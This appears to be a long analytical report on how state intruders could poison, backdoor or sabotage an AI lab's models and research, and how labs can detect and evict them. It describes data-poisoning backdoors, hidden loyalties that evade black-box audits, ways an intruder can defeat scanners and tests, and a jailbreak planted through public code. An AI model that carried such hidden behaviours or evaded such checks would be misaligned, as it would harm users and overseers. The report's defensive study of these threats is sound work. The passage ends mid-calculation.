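An intruder who only reads information inside a lab can still alter the models it builds. In an IAPS scenario set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the logins of several engineers who work on a model's main training. They work out how the lab's filters choose which documents to keep, then fill public code repositories with documents that will pass, which the lab collects itself. The lab's next coding model puts subtle security flaws into software whenever it recognises an American customer, and the lab takes about nine months to find out.

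The scenario is invented, but its intruder needs little more than a few staff accounts and plenty of time. Copying a file takes an afternoon, but learning what the filters reject, which colleagues approve code without reading it closely, and which tests a model must pass before release may take a year. The accounts may also let the intruder make changes. The researchers who broke into OpenAI in July 2026 used an employee's account to propose a change to its core code, and a real intruder would have wanted to know who had to approve it.

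With this knowledge, an intruder could plant hidden behaviour through the training data, alter the code that trains or tests a model, or quietly make the lab's research fail.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

A backdoor in a model is a hidden rule in its weights, unlike a network backdoor, which is a program that lets intruders return. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Attackers can implant the rule by secretly adding examples to the model's training data, a method researchers call data poisoning.

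Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. A team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

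The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later round of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An intruder has a particular advantage at this stage because fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, which outsiders can't easily reach. IAPS also thinks labs probably check this data less carefully than text from the web.

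A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is of little use to a spy, though. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The 1.8-trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples is also about 140 times the size of the largest model they trained.

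A filter forces an outsider to plant many more documents. If it catches 99.9 per cent of the poisoned ones, the outsider has to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. IAPS argues that even a filter this good is not enough, because 250,000 documents would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training text of a model with five trillion parameters. But publishing that many documents is a large operation that somebody might notice. An intruder with a copy of the filter can test drafts against it and publish only those that pass, which in this example cuts the number needed from 250,000 back to 250.

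### Loyalties that auditors miss

A model could also secretly favour a person or a government without a fixed trigger phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to encourage users with extreme views when acting on those views would help a particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of new test conversations of this kind, and almost never for other politicians or other users.

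They then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models, using five standard techniques and giving the auditor different amounts of information. The auditor found nothing when told only that models can have secret loyalties, or when also told what sort of user set off the behaviour. Some techniques worked once the auditor knew the politician's name, but the best result was success in 17 per cent of 30 attempts. A real auditor would have to guess whom the model served. Testing 50 possible masters under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A lab that suspects one particular state could shorten the list of masters.

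Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each training set. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. Random samples fail when the poison is rarer. Souly and colleagues poisoned about one part in 600,000 of the training text for their largest model, so a sample of 100 documents would almost certainly have contained none of it. The lab would have to screen everything and deal with the false alarms.

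Subtle behaviour seems to need more poisoned data. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a fixed trigger phrase within 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000. The figure of 250 documents therefore probably understates how much a spy would need to plant a useful loyalty, and more poisoned documents would give the screeners more to find. But other researchers have already beaten this kind of screening. IAPS describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model used as a judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it had an exact description of the attack.

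### Looking inside the model

A lab has its own weights, so it can also search them for a backdoor. Microsoft researchers built a scanner that tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, picks out phrases that recur, and checks which of them change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in four.

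The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, but a trigger can also be several short strings scattered through a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists triggers that vary, or that depend on some feature of the text, among those still hard to detect.

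A newer method aims only to find phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger. In one test from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's first suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Neither set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known what kind of phrase to look for.

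Other detectors monitor the model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes tests in which simple detectors of this kind scored moments just before misbehaviour higher than harmless moments more than 99 per cent of the time, in some cases without any information about the trigger. This is the most encouraging result here, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and had not tried to hide them from the detectors, as an intruder who had read the detectors' code might.

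### How to make a rival's research fail

The best-known precedent for sabotage by software is Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran while showing their operators false data that made everything look normal. Its makers wanted gradual damage that engineers could not trace to a cause. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* says that Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other machines.

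Fast16, a program from 2005, is a closer parallel for an AI lab because it sabotaged research. The security firm SentinelOne described it publicly only in April 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, it altered the results of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It lowered the reported pressure only after the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only inside an imploding bomb. The change was slight at first and grew with the density. The engineers may have concluded that a sound design had failed. David Albright, a physicist who studies Iran's nuclear programme, thinks the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran as the target, but he does not rule out North Korea or Syria.

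Fast16 could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to old software when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. Fast16 also spread through the internal network, so running the simulation on another computer would have given the same false result. Nobody knows how much it delayed the programme, and an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the numbers.

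AI labs also rely on experiments to decide what to build. They try a method on small models and use it in the next large one if the scores improve. Suppose a new method raises a test score by two points, but an intruder has changed the grading code to take two points off any model trained with that method. The researchers will drop the method and probably blame the idea. The intruder has sent no data out of the network, and the lab's next model works normally, so neither the limits on outgoing data nor the release tests would catch this.

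IAPS is too optimistic about such cases. It calls sabotage relatively easy to detect because a lab can monitor performance and benchmark scores, and it leaves attacks on training software out of scope despite calling them plausible. But a sabotaged model could still score higher than its predecessor, and benchmarks cannot show that it should have been better still. IAPS also thought states were unlikely to sabotage AI until AI mattered more to weapons and infrastructure. That point seems closer now that models have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

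IAPS's main complaint, that integrity gets less attention than secrecy, is better founded. RAND has published security levels for protecting weights and insights, but IAPS found no equivalent for tampering. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes integrity among its goals, but its strictest rules, such as the bandwidth cap on the connection out of the weight enclave, mainly prevent theft. IAPS has weaker evidence that attackers are already poisoning models. It cites a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories and later used it to get past the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. This shows that planted text can reach a training set, but not that a state has tried to plant any.

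### Signed records and second builds

A lab can at least make sure that the model it tested is the one it uses. It calculates a hash of the weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and signs the hash cryptographically. If an intruder later swaps in a poisoned copy, the copy's hash won't match the signed one.

Alterations are harder to detect during training because the weights change at every step. IAPS proposes saving a snapshot at each step, along with the data and settings that produced it, but expects storage to be a bottleneck. For a 3.6-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up 360 petabytes, or 360 terabytes if the lab saved only every thousandth step. A second team could then repeat the training between two snapshots and check that it gets the same weights, if it could avoid the rounding differences that also complicate inference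 verification.

Ordinary software is easier to reproduce than a trained model. Two teams compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the resulting programs byte by byte. This would expose a compromised build system like the one in the SolarWinds campaign, unless the intruder had compromised both teams' tools. But a match proves only that the recorded inputs produced the result, so if a model's recorded training data includes poisoned documents, the second team will reproduce the backdoor.

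The lab therefore needs to know where its data came from. IAPS recommends recording the source and date of each document, logging every change, and keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two people should have to approve any change to the data. These records can help trace a backdoor to its source after someone finds it, but they are less useful for detecting one, because a poisoned page from a public website has a genuine record.

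The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would have labs hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated checks had cleared it, with people reviewing anything flagged. According to the draft, reliable detection of malicious data "remains an open research problem", and the best current methods will not stop a sophisticated attacker. Labs would therefore record which version of the detector checked each item, so that they can recheck it when a better detector exists. The staging area would not catch documents that an intruder adds later from inside the network.

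### Tests that the intruder has read

A lab can check its filter by planting documents that the filter should catch, which IAPS calls canary testing. But an intruder who has the list of planted documents can weaken the filter for all other documents, and it will still pass the test.

The same problem affects tests of the finished model. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has altered its new model, and that a clean model always passes. If a test catches 80 per cent of alterations, a pass lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If the intruder has read the test and designed the alteration to evade it, the test might catch only 5 per cent, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 9.5 per cent. The lab should lean towards the higher figure, because anyone able to alter the model has probably been inside long enough to read the tests.

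Souly and colleagues justified publishing their results partly by arguing that an attacker has to choose the poison first, and that the defender can then inspect the data and the model. A hidden intruder who reads the test plans can instead choose the poison after seeing how the lab will look for it. The lab can restore the original order by writing its final tests after training ends and the weights are fixed. A small team would write them on machines with no connection to the main network, bring in a signed copy of the weights by hand, and grade the model's answers with its own code. Those machines would then hold another copy of the weights, which needs as much protection as the first.

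Even a secret test will rarely find a trigger phrase, because ten million questions are unlikely to include a random password by chance. Secret tests work better against damage or bias that appears in ordinary use. To find trigger phrases, the lab has to rely on searching the weights, and it should keep the scanner on the isolated machines too. Otherwise the intruder could adjust a backdoor until the scanner missed it.

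A test also stays secret only until people discuss it. Once staff have emailed one another about the results, the lab has to assume that the intruder knows the questions. It then needs new questions for the next model, which makes the two models harder to compare.

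## How can a lab find and remove an intruder it cannot see?

A lab that cannot rely on its alarms has to search for intruders itself. An alarm goes off only for behaviour that somebody foresaw, and an intruder who has read the alarm rules can avoid triggering them. Security teams therefore practise threat hunting, in which they guess how an intruder would behave in their network, work out what traces this would leave, and search the records for those traces.

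Suppose a lab's hunters guess that an intruder is using a network appliance to get back in, as the BRICKSTORM group did. They list every outside address that the lab's 400 appliances contacted in the past year. All but nine contacted only the manufacturer's update server, so the hunters investigate those nine. If all nine have innocent explanations, the hunters can keep the search running as an automatic alert and test another guess.

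Searching for the ways an intruder is likely to behave works better than searching for known malicious programs. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into a large federal agency as an unannounced exercise and used more than seven kinds of hidden program there. When the defenders found one, they wrote a search rule based on it, which turned up several similar programs but none of the other kinds. CISA points out that nearly all attackers still take the same steps: they run commands, open a channel to the outside, set up a way to stay, gain more privileges and use stolen credentials.

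A spy who only reads Dr Chen's files through her account skips most of those steps, but still needs a way to use the account. Hunters could look for a login session active on two devices at once, or for documents opened on her laptop while its screen is locked.

### Hunting without being watched

Hunters can also reveal their search to the intruder. At the federal agency, system administrators spent weeks looking into odd network activity without telling the agency's security team. CISA's team saw them searching and reinstalled its program in a different place. Other staff discussed active investigations using accounts on the compromised network. The agency also kept its monitoring rules in a folder that any user could read. The rules listed the locations that the monitoring ignored, so CISA's team put its programs in those locations.

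A lab should therefore copy its logs over a one-way connection to a separate network and hunt for intruders there. The federal agency had moved most of its hunting to a separate network, but CISA's team found a likely way into that network through a login-management server the team had already compromised. Hunters need their own laptops and accounts, and a login system that shares nothing with the one they are investigating.

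AI models could help review the large volume of records, since a company like Google logs millions of file transfers a day. There is little evidence so far about how many spies the models would catch. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise, which shows that defenders want to use them.

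The labs' head start in using their own models seems to be shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. An AI that hunts for intruders also needs access to nearly every log in the company, so its account would be one of the most useful for an intruder to steal.

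### Exercises with a friendly intruder

A lab's estimate depends most on the yearly chance of catching an intruder who is there, and the lab can try to measure that chance. It can give a friendly team an ordinary researcher's laptop and account, ask the team to steal a dummy recipe, and record when the defenders notice and how much the team has copied by then. The team starts inside instead of spending months breaking in, so the lab can repeat the exercise often.

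In CISA's exercise, which started from outside, the defenders had still not reported the intrusion when the team told them about it after five months. A fault in one of the team's programs had sent out 8 gigabytes in a single afternoon without setting off an alarm. The agency's security software had caught several of the team's tools, including the one that first got the team in, but staff did not always read the alerts. One exercise at a government agency can't show how often an AI lab would detect intruders. Hacktron did break into an AI lab, OpenAI, but it was testing how easily outsiders could get in, and it reported the break-in instead of staying.

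Suppose a lab runs 20 inside exercises of three months each and catches the team in five of them, a detection rate of 25 per cent a quarter. If that rate also held for real intruders and stayed the same all year, the lab would catch 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, of them within a year. If the lab started with a 30 per cent probability that an intruder was inside, a year without a detection would lower it to 12 per cent.

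The 68 per cent is probably too high, because intruders differ in skill. Suppose half of them are clumsy, with a 50 per cent chance of being caught each quarter, and the lab never catches the other half. The exercises would still give a rate of 25 per cent a quarter, but the lab would catch only 47 per cent of intruders in a year, and a quiet year would leave the probability of an intruder at 19 per cent. Further quiet years would hardly lower it, since almost all the remaining intruders would be ones the lab can't catch. The sample is also small, and with five catches in 20, the true quarterly rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent.

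Defenders also look better than they are when they are used to the testers' methods. The federal agency's staff were used to catching internal teams that used certain methods, and CISA's different methods got past nearly all of their detection. A lab can bring in outside teams for this reason. Microsoft has a tool that automatically runs simulated attacks on a regular schedule. It is useful for checking that old alarms still work, but less useful for estimating how a new opponent would fare.

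IFP, an American think tank, wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly mock attacks on strategically important AI systems. In some, the attackers would start with an employee's credentials. The agencies' teams could use flaws and methods that no commercial tester has. Four mock attacks a year would be too few for a good estimate, but they would be a much harder test than a commercial one.

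An exercise may also uncover a real spy, because when the defenders find something suspicious, they ask the friendly team whether it was responsible, and it may not have been. They have to ask every time, since assuming that anything odd was part of the exercise would help a real intruder.

### Closing every way in at once

Once the hunters find an intruder, they should resist the urge to delete the first backdoor they see. The intruder will notice and use another. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, written for victims of the Russian campaign of 2020, sets out the removal in a fixed order. Simplified, it goes like this:

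1. Map the whole foothold: which systems trust one another, which credentials were on the compromised machines, and what those credentials could open. If the organisation can't show that all the activity was innocent, it should assume that the intruder has the most powerful administrator credentials on the affected server.
2. Cut the network off from the internet.
3. Reset the central account that signs login passes on a Windows network. This has to happen twice, because the network goes on accepting passes signed with the previous password.
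4. Remove the known backdoors, check the built-in software of network devices against the manufacturer's originals, and rebuild every machine that the intruder altered.
5. Replace all secrets, including the passwords of staff, administrators and automatic services, and the keys that control network devices.
6. Restart everything, check that each step is complete, and tell senior leaders what risk remains before they decide to reconnect.

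Staff must plan all this away from the compromised network. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory M365 Compromise* tells the worst-affected organisations not to use any compromised system to discuss or record their plans. For a lab, this means using new phones and laptops that have never connected to the company's network, or meeting in person.

Skipping a step can undo the others. In CISA's exercise, the team had collected login keys that would have kept working after the agency changed its passwords. If an intruder has seven ways back in and the lab has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, the lab has only a 48 per cent chance of finding them all (0.9⁷). Organisations therefore have to keep watching for intruders after they reconnect. HIPAA Journal quotes CISA's warning that the SolarWinds group "has demonstrated extreme patience with follow-on activity".

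The steps require three to five days offline, according to the research site CPS-VO. A hypothetical lab that earns $50 million a day would lose $200 million in four days. Suppose the lab has $1 billion of secrets that an intruder has not yet reached. If it puts the chance of an intruder at 18 per cent, a removal that works 48 per cent of the time is worth at most 0.18 × 0.48 × $1 billion, or $86 million. That is less than the shutdown would cost, so the lab should not shut down on suspicion alone. Once the hunters find a real backdoor, the same removal is worth up to $480 million.

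The lab can limit the disruption by running the model for customers on separate machines with separate logins. It could then disconnect the research network without cutting off customers, provided the intruder had not reached those machines too.

### Act now or keep watching?

A lab that has found one of seven ways in can act immediately, or watch the intruder and look for the other six. Suppose acting now gives the 48 per cent chance of complete removal, and an intruder who survives stays for another year. On average, the intruder then stays for 0.52 × 365, or 190 days. If a fortnight of watching raises the chance of finding each way in to 97 per cent, the chance of finding all seven rises to 81 per cent. The average stay then falls to 14 days plus 0.19 × 365, or about 84 days.

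So watching can shorten the intrusion as a whole, but the lab may lose more in that fortnight than in the rest of the year. A thief sending out a compressed copy of the weights through text answers, which took 375 days in the earlier example, would get about 4 per cent of the file in two more weeks. Using images as well cut the whole theft to seven days. The lab usually won't know how much has already gone, and a thief who has 95 per cent of the model needs very little more time.

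When model weights are at risk, a sensible compromise is to block the intruder's route to them immediately and keep watching the rest of the intrusion. To disguise the block, the lab could announce routine maintenance on the machines that hold the weights, or quietly lower the limit on their outgoing data. A suspicious intruder might see through this and disappear, keeping other ways in for later. Losing track of the intruder would be a real setback, but the lab could resume its search, whereas it could not get the weights back once they were stolen.

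Slowing the connection doesn't help against the theft of ideas, so the lab needs a different compromise. If the intruder is reading Dr Chen's files, the lab could let her keep using her account for old and unimportant work while her team discusses anything new in person. The team would have to make this change gradually, since a sudden drop in the account's activity would also warn the intruder.

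Someone must have the authority to make these choices at any hour. Gekker and colleagues say that incident plans for AI companies should settle in advance who may isolate a model's servers, stop its training or restore an earlier copy known to be safe. The experts they consulted ranked such plans third for cost-effectiveness.

### Removing an intruder nobody has found

Some measures work even if the hunters find nothing. A lab can wipe its machines on a schedule and reinstall them from a trusted copy, so a hidden program survives for a week or a month instead of years. Suppose an intruder has a 2 per cent chance each day of getting back into a rebuilt machine. After t days, the chance that the machine is compromised is 1 − 0.98ᵗ. On average, the intruder would control it about 7 per cent of the time with weekly rebuilding, 25 per cent with monthly rebuilding and 86 per cent with yearly rebuilding.

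These figures hold only if the intruder has to break in again. If a password stolen from the old installation opens the new one, rebuilding keeps the intruder out for only minutes. The lab therefore needs to replace the credentials at the same time, or use credentials that expire within hours. CISA recommends that administrators' extra privileges expire and require a second login step. At the federal agency in its exercise, two powerful accounts still had passwords more than eight years old.

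An expiring credential stops an intruder who has copied it to another computer, but not one who is on Dr Chen's laptop every morning when she logs in, so the lab needs to rebuild the laptop too. It should rebuild whole groups of connected machines at once, or the intruder can move to a neighbouring machine and return the next day. The lab should copy the old disks before wiping them, to preserve the evidence of what the intruder did.

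Altered firmware can survive a software reinstallation. CISA advises reloading clean firmware onto network devices when removing an intruder, but tampered firmware might interfere with the reload or return false results when checked. Replacing the device is safer. New laptops for the eleven people who can read the lab's training plan would cost perhaps $33,000, but replacing tens of thousands of accelerators would cost hundreds of millions.

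| Foothold | Rebuild the machine | Replace the credentials | Replace the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden program on a laptop | Removes it | No effect | Removes it |
| Stolen password or login key | No effect | Removes it | No effect |
| Altered firmware | Often survives | No effect | Removes it if the new device is clean |
| Tampered update from a supplier | Returns with the software | No effect | Returns with the software |
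| Dishonest employee | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Listening device in a room | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The bottom three rows are a problem for any lab that hopes to clean its network without finding the intruder. If the supplier's update or the lab's own master copy contains the backdoor, every rebuild will reinstall it. The lab can compare programs built by two separate teams, but only for software whose source code it has.

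People are even harder to replace. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts. The article also lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases behind Silicon Valley's new concern about spies. A lab that moves its secrets from the network into meeting rooms also has to search those rooms.

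### What only governments can supply

Labs have begun hiring people who know how spy services work. Constantin, summarising the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. But former officials no longer have access to current intelligence files, and they can't threaten another state with sanctions.

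An intelligence service may learn of an intrusion by seeing stolen files on a foreign server or reading the intruder's messages. Because this notice doesn't depend on the lab's logs, it would help most against intruders whom the lab's hunters never catch. But the service may not want to reveal how it knows, so it might give the lab only the name of a machine and a suggestion to look at it. Some of the information would be classified, and the lab would need staff with clearance to receive it.

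Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than a company can. According to Gekker and colleagues, a US clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts, travel and other parts of a person's life, and may include a polygraph test. People who lie can face legal consequences. This vetting might catch an applicant with a false identity, but it would be less likely to catch an honest researcher whom a foreign service recruits two years later, so the agenda also calls for repeated checks.

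Deterrence works only if a state expects to be punished for stealing. Suppose a state values a stolen model at $1 billion, and expects a 20 per cent chance that anybody discovers the theft and a 50 per cent chance that the United States then responds. The response would have to cost the state more than $10 billion to outweigh the gain. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve that figure, so better hunting for intruders would allow a smaller response to deter theft.

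Gekker and colleagues say that the US government can usually work out who carried out a major operation but has more trouble proving it in public. They also found no clear American commitment about what would happen to a state that stole a model. Making one with a public list of protected labs would tell adversaries which targets matter most.

The experts behind their agenda ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance and the sharing of threat information and incident reports second. Fourteen people scored the proposals at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be, so a few different participants could have changed the order. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI labs and governments, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which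 makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses all this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Red-teaming standards ranked second in cost-effectiveness, and that result still deserves some caution because Irregular could profit from them, whereas it has less to gain from a deterrence strategy.

The US government may offer AI companies much of what the agenda asks for. The presidential memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and better security for data centres, but the memorandum does not require agencies to offer all of these. The deadline passed on 3 October.

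Former officials told Congress in July that protection against spies had not kept up, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House had ordered agencies to help protect American AI, but had no programme for this like its dedicated one for defending quantum research against foreign spying. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which says it works with industry, though its stated mission focuses on the government's national security systems and defence contractors.

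Public warnings, such as the September advisory on Chinese distillation, reach every lab but can't identify which ones have an intruder. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government had asked labs to pause some work related to breaking encryption, partly because officials feared China could steal it. He noted that the labs still handle their own security.

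*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which ran the exercise and wrote the removal guide, has no visible role in the White House's new AI task force. A lab that found an intruder tomorrow could follow CISA's published steps, but it might not be used to calling CISA, even though CISA has the most relevant experience.

Britain announced a package of AI security measures in October, including planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the package's purpose as protecting the country from powerful AI, which is different from protecting an AI lab from spies. But the AI Security Institute works directly with developers and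 has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

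## What should a lab train if it expects its work to be stolen?

A lab that can't be sure of removing every intruder can still limit what they could steal by choosing what to train. A stolen model is less dangerous if it never learned how to make a pathogen. The most drastic option is to delay a training run until the lab can protect the resulting model. Labs have written rules about this, and at least one has since loosened its own.

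### Must a lab be secure before it trains?

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in 2023, Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, including protection against theft. For its most capable models of 2025, it required strong protection against non-state attackers. In May of that year, it stopped requiring this protection to work against sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state had compromised. According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main danger at that stage was that large numbers of people would get help making weapons, and a prompt that gets past a model's refusals seemed a likelier route to that than theft.

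In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most for a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. For such a model, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, the level meant to stop most standard state operations. Its own plan includes central logs of all critical development work and research into stronger security, but doesn't commit the company to SL4.

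Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it published the new policy. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness. One company also could not provide the strictest protection alone, since RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible". The last reason supports the change less than it seems to, because Anthropic recommends SL4, not SL5.

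Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is blunter in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. The old rule also gave everybody involved a reason to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous whenever calling it dangerous would force a pause. Any rule that makes training depend on security has this problem, unless somebody outside the company decides how dangerous the model is.

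Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, or strong evidence that every such competitor has better safeguards than its own. If Anthropic assumed that an undetected intruder was already inside, these commitments would hardly ever apply, because an unknown competitor might already have copied its work. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose the same danger anyway, the policy requires explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors.

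Outsiders disagreed about the new policy. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that "almost no meaningful commitments" about model releases remained. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, favored honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but expressed concern that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

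OpenAI has kept the older kind of rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, High capability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified what Critical capability would require. When OpenAI announced these rules in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust them if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

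In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking, and its models had just broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other research jobs had to wait until they met a new security standard. The new measures were meant to contain OpenAI's models, but some also hinder spies. For instance, breaking into one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI's response shows that a lab can delay training to improve security, at least for a few weeks.

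The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level SL2 for models that give substantial help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind treats the strictest of these levels as one the whole field would have to adopt.

The law requires less than these frameworks do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a level of security or forbid training without one. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a spy who copied a model and used it quietly. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a new law that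 would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories name the attackers that their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they report stolen weights within five days of learning about the theft. These commitments don't help if the company never learns about the theft. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a chapter on security, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

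### The case for waiting

Since neither these rules nor the law settle the question, a lab has to decide for itself whether to put off a training run. The argument for waiting has four premises:

- somebody will probably steal the model if the lab trains it now;
- the stolen model would do serious harm;
- a delay would make theft less likely;
- rivals would not soon build an equally dangerous model anyway.

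The evidence does not show that theft of the weights is probable. It is more plausible that an intruder has read the lab's plans for training its next model. If so, delaying training would no longer protect the method, and a state with enough chips could train a similar model while the lab waits.

How much harm a stolen model would do depends on the thief. Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team and now studies dangerous AI abilities as head of Palisade Research, argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that an organisation willing to steal a powerful model is probably under pressure and unlikely to follow the lab's safety plans. But a state has good reason to keep a stolen model away from terrorists, who might use it against that state. The most likely harms from a state are probably more break-ins and faster weapons research. Someone less cautious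 might also steal the model from the original thief.

A delay makes theft less likely only if the lab's security improves faster than the attackers do. The strictest protection could take years to build. Ladish cited a RAND suggestion that some of the necessary research might take five years, and guessed that the whole effort would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Shorter delays can still be useful. Anthropic thinks its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad set of security improvements is 1 July 2027. Waiting a few months would let the company finish the improvements first, although they might not stop a determined state. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that extreme security matters most when AI begins to speed up AI research, and that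 even SL4 seems too weak then.

If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, as in Britain's tests, a thief who steals a newly released model gets its hacking abilities about half a year early. That might be enough time to do great damage, but a lab that delayed for two years to prevent it would be protecting abilities that anyone could download by then. The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already freely available. Waiting protects more if the lab is far ahead of its rivals, or if it never meant to release its best model.

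A simple calculation shows how these premises fit together. Suppose that a model is worth 100 units if the lab trains it now, with a 40 per cent chance of theft. A delay would cost 30 units but cut the chance of theft to 10 per cent. If a theft does H units of harm, the expected results are:

Train now = 100 − 0.4H

Wait = 100 − 30 − 0.1H

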